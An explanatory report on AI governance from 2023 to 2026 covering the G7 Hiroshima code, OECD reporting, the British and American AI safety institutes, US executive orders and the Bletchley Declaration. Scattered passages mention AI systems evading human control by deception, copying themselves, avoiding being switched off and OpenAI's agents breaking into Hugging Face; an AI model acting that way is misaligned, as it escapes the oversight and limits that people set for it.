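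The other three actions concern a developer's wider work rather than a particular release. The eighth is to prioritize research on safety, security and social risks. The ninth is to build systems that address problems such as climate change, global health and education, which many companies would want to do anyway. The tenth is to help develop international technical standards.

### The risks on the list

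Under the first action, the G7 named seven kinds of risk that developers should consider when they test a system:

- **Weapons:** a system might make it easier to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Cyber attack:** it might find weaknesses in other computer systems and exploit them.
- **Health and safety:** it might control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure.
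- **Self-replication:** a model might make copies of itself or train other models.
- **Harm to society and individuals:** it might discriminate against people or break privacy law.
- **Democracy and human rights:** it might help to spread disinformation.
- **Chain reactions:** one event might lead to others that harm "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

Neither the AI topics in the May communiqué nor the ministers' September draft included weapons or self-replication, so the G7 added both to its text in less than eight weeks. The list covers misuse well but addresses loss of control only indirectly, through self-replication.

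The G7 also did not mention extinction. The largest harm it described was to a whole city, which would often kill fewer people than a catastrophe defined as several million deaths. A chain reaction through an "entire domain", such as banking, could do much wider damage. But developers commit only to "devote attention" to the seven risks "as appropriate", and the G7 did not rank them. A developer could therefore study discrimination thoroughly and biological weapons briefly, and still say it had followed the code.

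### Applying the code to a new model

Suppose a company in Osaka has trained a model that is much better at biology than its last one. Company staff and several outside biologists send the model 200 requests for help with making a pathogen, and it gives useful answers to 30 (15%). The company trains the model further to refuse such requests and repeats the test. The model now helps with 4 (2%). The company records both results and keeps the model's weights on machines that only a few employees can use.

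The developer must then decide whether 2% is low enough. The G7 wanted systems not to pose "unreasonable risks" but did not say which risks would be unreasonable, so two companies could make opposite decisions and both claim to follow the code. A cautious company might hold the model back, while another might release it because the four answers contained little that a biology student could not find in a library.

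If the company releases the model, it publishes a report on the tests, the results and the uses for which the model is unsuitable. It can leave out the four successful requests, since publishing them would help an attacker. Three weeks later a user discovers that the model answers dangerous questions when he asks it to write a scene for a novel. The company pays him a reward, changes the model and warns other developers. It should also tell the public authorities "as appropriate", and the company decides whether it is.

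Some developers have promised to explain more than this. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI committed to publishing its reasons for releasing a model in major cases, along with the scope of its testing and the results for each category of danger. Microsoft committed to sharing a model's risk classification. Only three of the companies in the study promised to keep publishing risk assessments, and most just listed the kinds of risk they considered.

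### Missing thresholds, deadlines and enforcement

The G7 did not define which systems count as "the most advanced". The executive order of the same day used a threshold of training compute, so a company could tell whether the rules applied to it. The code also sets no threshold for danger. In the preamble, the G7 governments called it unacceptable to develop or deploy systems that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, but they did not explain how a developer could tell whether a risk was substantial.

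The code also sets no deadlines. A developer can start following it whenever it likes, and may publish a transparency report a day or a year after a release. The code uses "as appropriate", "where appropriate" or a similar phrase more than a dozen times.

The G7 also gave no one the job of enforcing the code. The governments promised only to develop monitoring tools that would "help organizations stay accountable". They could hardly have done much more within the G7, and a treaty would have taken years to negotiate. A voluntary text could be ready within months, and it still gave companies and officials a common list of things to check.

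### How much force should it have?

The G7 members did not agree on how binding the rules for AI should be, so they wrote the texts to allow for different approaches. In May the leaders accepted that approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary", according to Ukrinform's *G7 calls to adopt international technical standards for artificial intelligence*. In September the ministers said that each jurisdiction might use laws, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination, and the code has a similar clause.

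The European Union was already negotiating the AI Act, so for the EU the code could be at most a stopgap. Consistent with that view, the code calls on organisations to follow its actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

The United States had started with voluntary promises, and the code extended that approach to other countries. Biden's order added some legal requirements in the United States, but the G7's eleven actions remained nonbinding.

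Japan was preparing guidance for its own companies. 上河辺 describes a draft from September 2023 with separate advice for those who design algorithms, train models, build services, operate them or use them at work. Teramura and Iida date the final guidelines to April 2024 and a Japanese AI law to May 2025. Japan also put more effort than the other G7 members into spreading the code abroad. In May 2024 Kishida announced a Friends Group of countries that support it. A year later the group had 56 countries and regions, including Kenya, Laos and Argentina.

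A company that trains a very large model and sells it in Europe must follow European law whether or not it adopts the G7 code, which is voluntary. The code is useful to such a company mainly because one set of internal procedures might satisfy several governments.

### The reporting framework

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers committed in the Trento Declaration to monitoring how organisations applied the code. They gave the work to the OECD, which tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the questionnaire works and the results of its first year.

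An organisation answers 39 questions in seven sections:

1. How it identifies and evaluates risks.
2. How it manages risks and protects its information.
3. What it publishes about its advanced systems.
4. Who is responsible for risk, and how it handles incidents.
5. How it tells users that content comes from AI.
6. What it spends on safety research and reducing social risks.
7. How it tries to benefit people and improve their understanding of AI.

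The OECD publishes the full answers online and invites organisations to update them every year. Organisations describe their general practices, and their answers may cover one model, the whole company or both. To take part, an organisation has to be in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation, which probably excludes Chinese developers.

The first 19 reports came out in spring 2025, and OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the organisations that wrote them. Of the seven White House companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, while Amazon, Meta and Inflection did not. Amazon had committed to the scheme in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Japanese companies such as NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank were well represented. The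 list also includes a South Korean preparatory school, which is unlikely to be developing frontier models.

By late November there were 24 reports, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. Bogen and colleagues count none from organisations based in Britain, France or Italy, which are all G7 members. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire had completed it.

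### What the reports contain

*G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's fairly positive analysis of the first 20 reports, found that larger technology companies had more advanced ways to evaluate risks and paid more attention to risks for society as a whole. Some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would receive extra safeguards. The G7 had not set such limits, so these developers chose their own and can change them. Few organisations had adopted watermarks or other technical ways to trace AI-generated content.

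Several participants said that writing the report had unexpectedly helped their technical, legal and executive staff to work together. This is useful because a company can hardly manage a serious risk if its lawyers do not know what its engineers test. But the evidence for this benefit, like nearly all the evidence in the analysis, comes from the companies themselves.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read all 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. About half of the 110 survey respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. They were hard to compare because thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one was mainly about specific models.

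Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming but seldom gave error rates or test scores, so readers could not tell how well it worked. Some companies that build foundation models gave less detail than smaller organisations and sent readers to their own websites, which they can change later. The questions contributed to the lack of detail, because many were about whether an organisation did something, not exactly what it did.

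A ranking might have pushed companies to give better answers, but participants strongly opposed one when researchers at the University of Tokyo and the OECD asked them. They argued it would penalize companies for being honest. A company that admitted to a failed safety test could indeed look worse than one that never ran the test. But without some comparison, a customer or regulator has little reason to read the reports, and a careful developer gains little from writing one.

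### Participation in 2026

The first round ended with 25 reports. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework in Paris, during France's G7 presidency. The new version is shorter and more structured, covers AI agents, and lets model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI answer the questions that concern them. This should help firms like TELUS Digital, which had marked several sections of the first version "not applicable" because it did not deploy advanced AI.

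More than 50 organisations had pledged to report, according to OECD (2026). They include Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller companies. Anthropic and Google, which reported in the first round, are not on the list, and neither are Meta and xAI. All four can still report without pledging. The OECD set a deadline of 1 September for reports to be included in its next analysis.

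The OECD particularly wants small and medium-sized companies to report. Their reports will give a fuller picture of how businesses use AI, but they won't reveal much about catastrophic risk. The Paris transport operator RATP has pledged to report, but it knows far less than a few frontier developers about whether a model can help someone make a virus.

The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Under its rules for the new version's trial, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm only that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. Being listed does not certify that a company follows the code. The OECD may remove an organisation that gave false information or acted against its own report, so a company that exaggerated its safety tests would risk being removed from the web page if someone found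 out.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) want companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. They studied public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers that are not listed on a stock exchange, and a company may manage a risk without writing about it.

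AI reporting has been compared with climate reporting, which also began with voluntary and inconsistent statements. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to those of similar European companies. Emissions are much easier to measure than the chance that a model will help a terrorist, so a legal duty to report on AI might achieve less unless governments also agreed on how to test for such dangers.

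## Did the United States and Britain compete to lead on AI safety?

In 2023, Britain and the United States each decided to create an AI safety institute so that the government could test AI models itself. They announced the institutes within a week of each other, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and commentators soon accused the United States of upstaging Britain.

### What was Britain's £100 million for?

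When Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for the new Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, they presented it mainly as an investment in growth. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go towards infrastructure and buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capabilities and wide adoption of foundation models. Donelan also promised to prioritise safety and reliability, because the public and businesses would not use systems they did not trust.

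Seven weeks later, Sunak told London Tech Week that the same £100 million meant Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government. He was now describing as safety spending money that ministers had first intended largely for infrastructure and procurement.

Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce on 18 June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, so that he could make decisions quickly. Because he was a technology investor, he agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, according to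 a UK Parliament statement.

### The request for model weights

In June OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. TIME reports that Downing Street had negotiated this wording with the companies but not the technical details. Access might mean a copy of the model on a secure government computer, or just a link to a chatbot on the company's own machines.

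The British government first asked the companies for their model weights. Testers who have the weights can study how a model works inside and retrain it to see what it might do without its safeguards, which they can't do through a chat window that shows only the model's answers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from thieves. If they gave the weights to Britain, other governments, democratic or not, could ask for the same.

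Officials soon found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake. They thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies, which could withdraw access altogether.

But if the tests ran on a company's machines, its staff might watch them and adjust the model to pass. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models.

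This made it harder to test for knowledge of weapons, but the testers found a workaround. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. If a model can give detailed advice on designing experiments with the harmless virus, it can do the same for the dangerous one.

### Sunak's speech of 26 October

A week before the summit, the British government published its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Speaking that day at the Royal Society in London, Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). In the "most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement but told people not to lose sleep over the risk, and acknowledged that some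 experts thought it would never happen.

Sunak argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework", especially since only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he would not rush to regulate, because he did not see how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Britain would instead set up what he called the world's first AI safety institute.

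It was reasonable for the government to learn more before making laws, but the companies controlled how much it could learn. If a company refused a test, or released a model after a bad result, Sunak had no law to use against it.

The taskforce became the institute on 2 November, with Hogarth still in charge. Its mission was to prevent "surprise" to Britain and humanity from sudden advances in AI, and it would test models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It would also get priority use of new public supercomputers.

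### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed his order on 30 October, four days after Sunak's speech. The order was far broader than the British programme and included instructions on workers' rights, discrimination, consumer protection and privacy. GZERO Media (2023) points out that a president cannot make new law by executive order and can only direct departments to use powers they already have.

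For the most powerful models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence. His order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that posed, or could easily be modified to pose, a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

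Biden gave three examples of such risks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically find and exploit weaknesses in many computer systems, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example put loss of control into a presidential order, after the White House had set the subject aside in 2016.

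The order required companies to tell the government about their current and planned training, who owned the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until officials wrote guidance on testing, those results had to include any tests companies had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself. Many leading companies had made similar promises at the White House in July, but the order would make reporting compulsory.

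Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. He told the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring American providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

None of these rules required a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Officials might learn from a report that a model could help a terrorist, but they would have needed some other power to stop its release.

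### How to compute a threshold

The commerce secretary could define which models the reporting rules covered. Until the secretary did so, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. A common approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Each token takes about six operations per weight, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

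A company that trains a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text will use about 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. If the company doubles the data, the total rises to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and it must report. A biology model with 20 billion weights and a trillion tokens of sequence data needs only 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth as many, but its developer must report too. Biden presumably set a lower threshold for biology models because even a small one might help someone design a pathogen.

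Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The rule covered clusters in a single data centre, with fast connections between the machines, that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 11.6 days and the biological threshold in less than 17 minutes. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, though, and at 40% of full speed, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 29 days.

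Brent Skorup of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research centre, told GZERO Media that many modest-sized and open-source companies would face unexpected scrutiny. This seems unlikely under the general threshold, since few modest-sized companies could afford a month on such a cluster, but it is more plausible under the biological one.

### Harris in London

Before she left for Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris said America could "build global consensus in a way that no other country can", according to a column reposted by Today in the Markets. On 1 November, during the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, she gave a speech at the American embassy in London.

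In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI could help people carry out vast cyberattacks or make biological weapons that endangered millions of lives. She said these were often called existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. She then described harms that people were already suffering. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She also suggested that disinformation might be existential for democracy.

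In the three personal cases, Harris used "existential" to mean that a harm can destroy everything that matters to one person. None of them is an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. Using the word this way could blur a useful distinction, because the tests that find a biased algorithm will not find a model that can design a virus. But she kept the two kinds of harm apart when she concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

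Sunak's government had already defined AI safety almost as broadly, and he had told the Royal Society his institute would examine everything from bias to the most extreme risks. He and Harris differed mainly in emphasis and on regulation. Harris called voluntary commitments an initial step and said that without strong government oversight, some technology companies put profit before the public. She wanted Congress to pass laws quickly.

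She also announced an American AI safety institute, to be housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists its tasks, including testing models for dangerous capabilities and writing technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as watermarks and discrimination.

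### Did Washington upstage London?

The case that they competed rests mostly on timing. Biden signed his AI order two days before the summit, and Harris announced the American AI safety institute the day before Britain launched "the world's first". Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive. At Bletchley Park, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told delegates that countries had to solve global problems together but "we will compete as nations". Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reports both quotations and adds that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention.

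ITPro Today's *World leaders are gathering* overstated the difference between British and American priorities. It contrasted Sunak's talk of doomsday with the White House's focus on tangible problems such as bias and lost jobs, but Biden's order also dealt with biological weapons and models that evade human control.

Bloomberg News also has the best evidence for coordination. A British official said the Americans had told Britain of their planned institute months earlier, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said the two governments had worked closely on the summit and the announcements. Officials from both countries had good reason to deny a quarrel, but the documents of that week partly support them, because they describe cooperation that could hardly have been arranged overnight. The White House fact sheet of 1 November already mentions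 cooperation with Britain's planned institute. The British launch announcement the next day includes a partnership between the two institutes and a statement from Raimondo that they would work "in lockstep".

The evidence of competition is weaker for Biden's order, because the British official spoke only about the institute. The White House may have chosen the date so that it could present the order at the summit, and it may not have minded taking some of the attention.

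Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development". At Bletchley Park, Harris praised his "great leadership" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*). Both would have praised each other in public even if their governments were competing, so these remarks are weak evidence that they weren't.

The two governments probably competed for credit and for influence over standards while cooperating on the testing itself. The competition was uneven. According to Bloomberg News, Britain's AI industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment in the previous year, less than a tenth of the American figure. Dev Saxena of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that Downing Street deserved credit for a great event, but that the White House had set out the most detailed AI policy of any American administration.

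John Thornhill of the Financial Times called the summit "worthy but toothless", according to MoneyWeek's *The jury's out on the AI summit at Bletchley Park*. In what appears to be the same column, reposted by Today in the Markets, he predicted that Biden's order would prove far more consequential than the declaration governments signed there, but the order lasted less than fifteen months.

### The two institutes in practice

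On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model, do research together, share information and explore staff exchanges. The summary uses the word "intend" throughout, which suits a promise more than a treaty.

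The two countries did carry out joint tests. They found that one version of Anthropic's model Claude was better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, TIME reports. They also found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards.

The table compares the institutes as they stood at the start of 2025, mostly from TIME's reporting.

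| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £100 million (about $127 million) | About a tenth of Britain's |
| Staff | Well-known researchers hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, working with national security officials | Part of NIST, in offices in Maryland and Colorado that TIME described as mouldy |
| Legal power | None over companies | None of its own, though Biden's order let the Commerce Department demand reports |
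| Access to models | Promised by three companies in June 2023 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 |
| Early results | 16 models tested, at least three of them before release | Joint tests with Britain |

Britain was ahead on money and experience, but the leading companies were American or, like Google DeepMind, had American owners. If the two countries stopped cooperating, only the United States could demand access. In October 2024 Biden strengthened the American institute's position by assigning it to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, on classified evaluations.

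Neither institute could certify that a model was safe. Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out every risk, and that only the companies could run some of the necessary experiments. The British institute often kept its results secret and did not say whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell how much safer its work had made the models.

### New names and new missions

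Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Three days later he told his advisers to review everything officials had done under it and to write an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025). The president no longer required reports from companies that trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

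Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that February. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, and ministers said it would no longer study bias or freedom of speech. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought the government was aligning itself with Trump. His vice president, JD Vance, had just told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Hogarth replied that the institute had focused on security from the start. But Sunak had explicitly asked it to study social harms, and it had invited grant applications on them.

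Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed focused on AI running out of control. That judgment now looks premature, because the institute later convened the experts who write the International AI Safety Report, and the 2026 edition discusses loss of control at length.

On the same day as the renaming, the government announced that it would explore using Anthropic's Claude in public services. Britain was becoming a partner of a company whose models it tested, and officials may find it harder to criticise a product they depend on.

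The American institute also lost the word "safety" from its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still evaluates models for the Commerce Department. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which gave American "dominance" as a reason for leading in AI. Until the spring of 2026, his administration's stated aim was to remove obstacles for developers.

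### Britain's early look at Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company held it back from general release. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the British institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access. Within a week the institute published an evaluation in which it warned that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

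By then the institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models and had access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CEPA also gives some evidence on whether testing makes models safer, which TIME had left open. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. A voluntary system can work well when a company wants to know about its mistakes, but this one has not yet had to deal publicly with a developer that disagreed with the institute and released a model anyway.

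Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the American government was "very robust" because the two countries already shared intelligence. He is not a neutral judge, but Anthropic's decision to share Mythos with Britain supports his claim.

### Washington starts approving releases

Mythos changed policy in Washington too. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a testing programme for models with advanced abilities in cyber operations. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way to measure those abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

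Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. Trump defined danger more narrowly than Biden had, since he did not ask officials to test for loss of control or for whether models could help with biological weapons. The order also states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

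Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice it also ended access for the American public. The models became available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

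Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news". In July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that a programme is not really voluntary if the government has just shown what it can do to a company that displeases it.

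The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank, and the article's author, Adam Conner, also wrote *The Many Open Questions*, so the two are not independent. But a June essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that a president can now decide in secret which company may release a model and which must wait, without a published standard that a company could use to challenge him in court.

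The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News reported in September that the framework was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents, but in the autumn the administration declined to hand over the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

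Biden had required companies to report to the government but left them free to release their models. Trump promised not to require permission, but within weeks his officials were deciding when two of the leading companies could release their models. This gave the US government far more control over frontier AI in 2026 than either the American or British government had sought in 2023. That control rests on export law and informal pressure, and a later president could use it differently.

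It also leaves Britain in a weaker position than its institute's record suggests. Cavanaugh and Singer wrote in July, in Andy Burnham's first week as prime minister, that nobody could be sure on what terms Britain would have access to the most advanced AI. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose its early access even if Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted its opinion.

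## What did governments agree at Bletchley Park?

All the governments at the Bletchley Park summit accepted one text, the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023. The next day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing new AI models. The participants also backed a scientific report on AI risk and promised to hold further summits. None of these agreements was legally binding.

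### Who was in which room

About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government's list of confirmed guests, dated 31 October, has 27 foreign governments, seven international organisations and more than eighty companies, universities and nonprofits. It includes the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which organised that spring's two public warnings, as well as groups better known for their work on present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League.

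On the first day the guests split into eight roundtables that mixed officials, executives, academics and campaigners. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and AI's effects on society. The other four covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the discussion of loss of control. Her group thought that current models posed no existential risk, and was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But it also thought that tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause in parts of it, might be suitable in the near term. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the roundtables, officially records this version of the March letter's demand, though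 Britain stressed that the summaries were not its policy.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection AI, similarly told reporters that he opposed a pause for the time being but expected the industry to have to consider one "very seriously" within about five years, according to Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*.

On the second day, Sunak met a small group of leaders, company executives and experts while Donelan held sessions with ministers from the participating countries. The summaries of those sessions, also published as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), cover election disinformation, skills and public services, but do not mention loss of control.

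Vidushi Marda of the nonprofit REAL ML, who is based in Bangalore, asked Perrigo why most of the civil society guests came from the United States and Britain. She also said most of the consequential decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

### How many countries joined?

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the summit's declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names them all. Accounts of the summit differ on the number of signatories, giving 27, 28 or 29.

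The figure of 27 is the number of foreign governments, excluding Britain. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not attend, and Chile attended without being on it, so the total stayed the same. RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) counted 29 countries plus the EU, one too many at the time. That figure became correct on 23 October 2024, when New Zealand joined. Mexico adds to the confusion because it is on the list of countries attached to the summit's statement on the scientific report but not in the declaration.

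### "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"

The declaration was notable because the governments said there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models.

The Bletchley Declaration did not define "catastrophic" or say how likely such harm was. The words "deliberate or unintentional" cover a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus, a system that escapes its developers' control, and an ordinary fault in software that runs a power grid. The declaration also defined frontier AI to include models more capable than any that existed, so a minister could accept its warning of catastrophic harm without believing that GPT-4 was dangerous.

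In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of substantial risk. "Issues of control" is milder than "loss of control", and could describe a chatbot that ignores an instruction as well as a machine that nobody can switch off. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that might amplify disinformation. They thought these risks arose partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

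The declaration says that AI has the potential to cause catastrophic harm, which Sunak had spent October urging other governments to accept. It does not mention extinction or existential risk, but it goes further than the OECD's principles or UNESCO's recommendation, and this time both the United States and China agreed to the text.

The declaration discusses present harms before it turns to frontier risk. The governments observed that people already used AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues to address, and called all of them "critically important" and urgent. The text did not rank discrimination below catastrophe, but the governments mostly welcomed existing bodies' work on present harms, while they wrote a new agenda of their own for frontier risk.

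### The British risk papers

The UK government had prepared three papers for the summit. The main one, *Frontier AI*, sorted the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It described two ways to lose control. People might gradually hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems were cheaper or better, until taking those decisions back became too difficult. Or a system might actively reduce human control.

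The paper called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed", but it found early signs of some relevant abilities. In one study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and afterwards they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. But the AI agents of 2023 often got stuck in loops, and no system could survive and copy itself online unaided. This description of agents was soon outdated, as became clear when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

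They were also careful in their claims about biological weapons. Models could give tailored laboratory instructions, but studies had not yet compared this help with what a person could find through an ordinary web search, so nobody could say how much danger the models added.

For the second paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), officials consulted more than fifty experts. Their estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The officials noted that many who predicted an early arrival had a commercial interest in doing so. They concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, but added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace safeguards, gain control over critical systems and avoid being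 switched off.

The summary of Teo's roundtable repeats the sentence about ruling out an existential threat almost word for word, but omits the remark that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. British officials apparently reused their own wording, so the roundtable summaries are imperfect evidence of what delegates said.

The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew on intelligence assessments. It judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, and that cyberattacks, fraud and other digital threats were the most serious. It also judged that terrorists planning sophisticated physical attacks would "almost certainly" still be held back by their need for materials and equipment. The paper uses that phrase to mean a probability of 95% or more.

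The declaration follows these papers closely in its definition of frontier AI, its three kinds of risk and its emphasis on unpredictability. It also covers specialised systems with dangerous abilities, which the main paper left out. It mentions neither the existential threat nor the experts' disagreement about severe risks, so its sentence on catastrophe is milder than the papers' analysis but has fewer caveats.

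The governments also left out the main paper's economic argument, which was that companies may spend too little on safety because society bears much of the harm, and that competition may push developers to cut corners. The declaration contains nothing about competition between developers or the concentration of market power. The 28 countries probably found it easier to agree that a danger existed than to agree that the business of their leading companies made it worse.

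### What the governments promised to do

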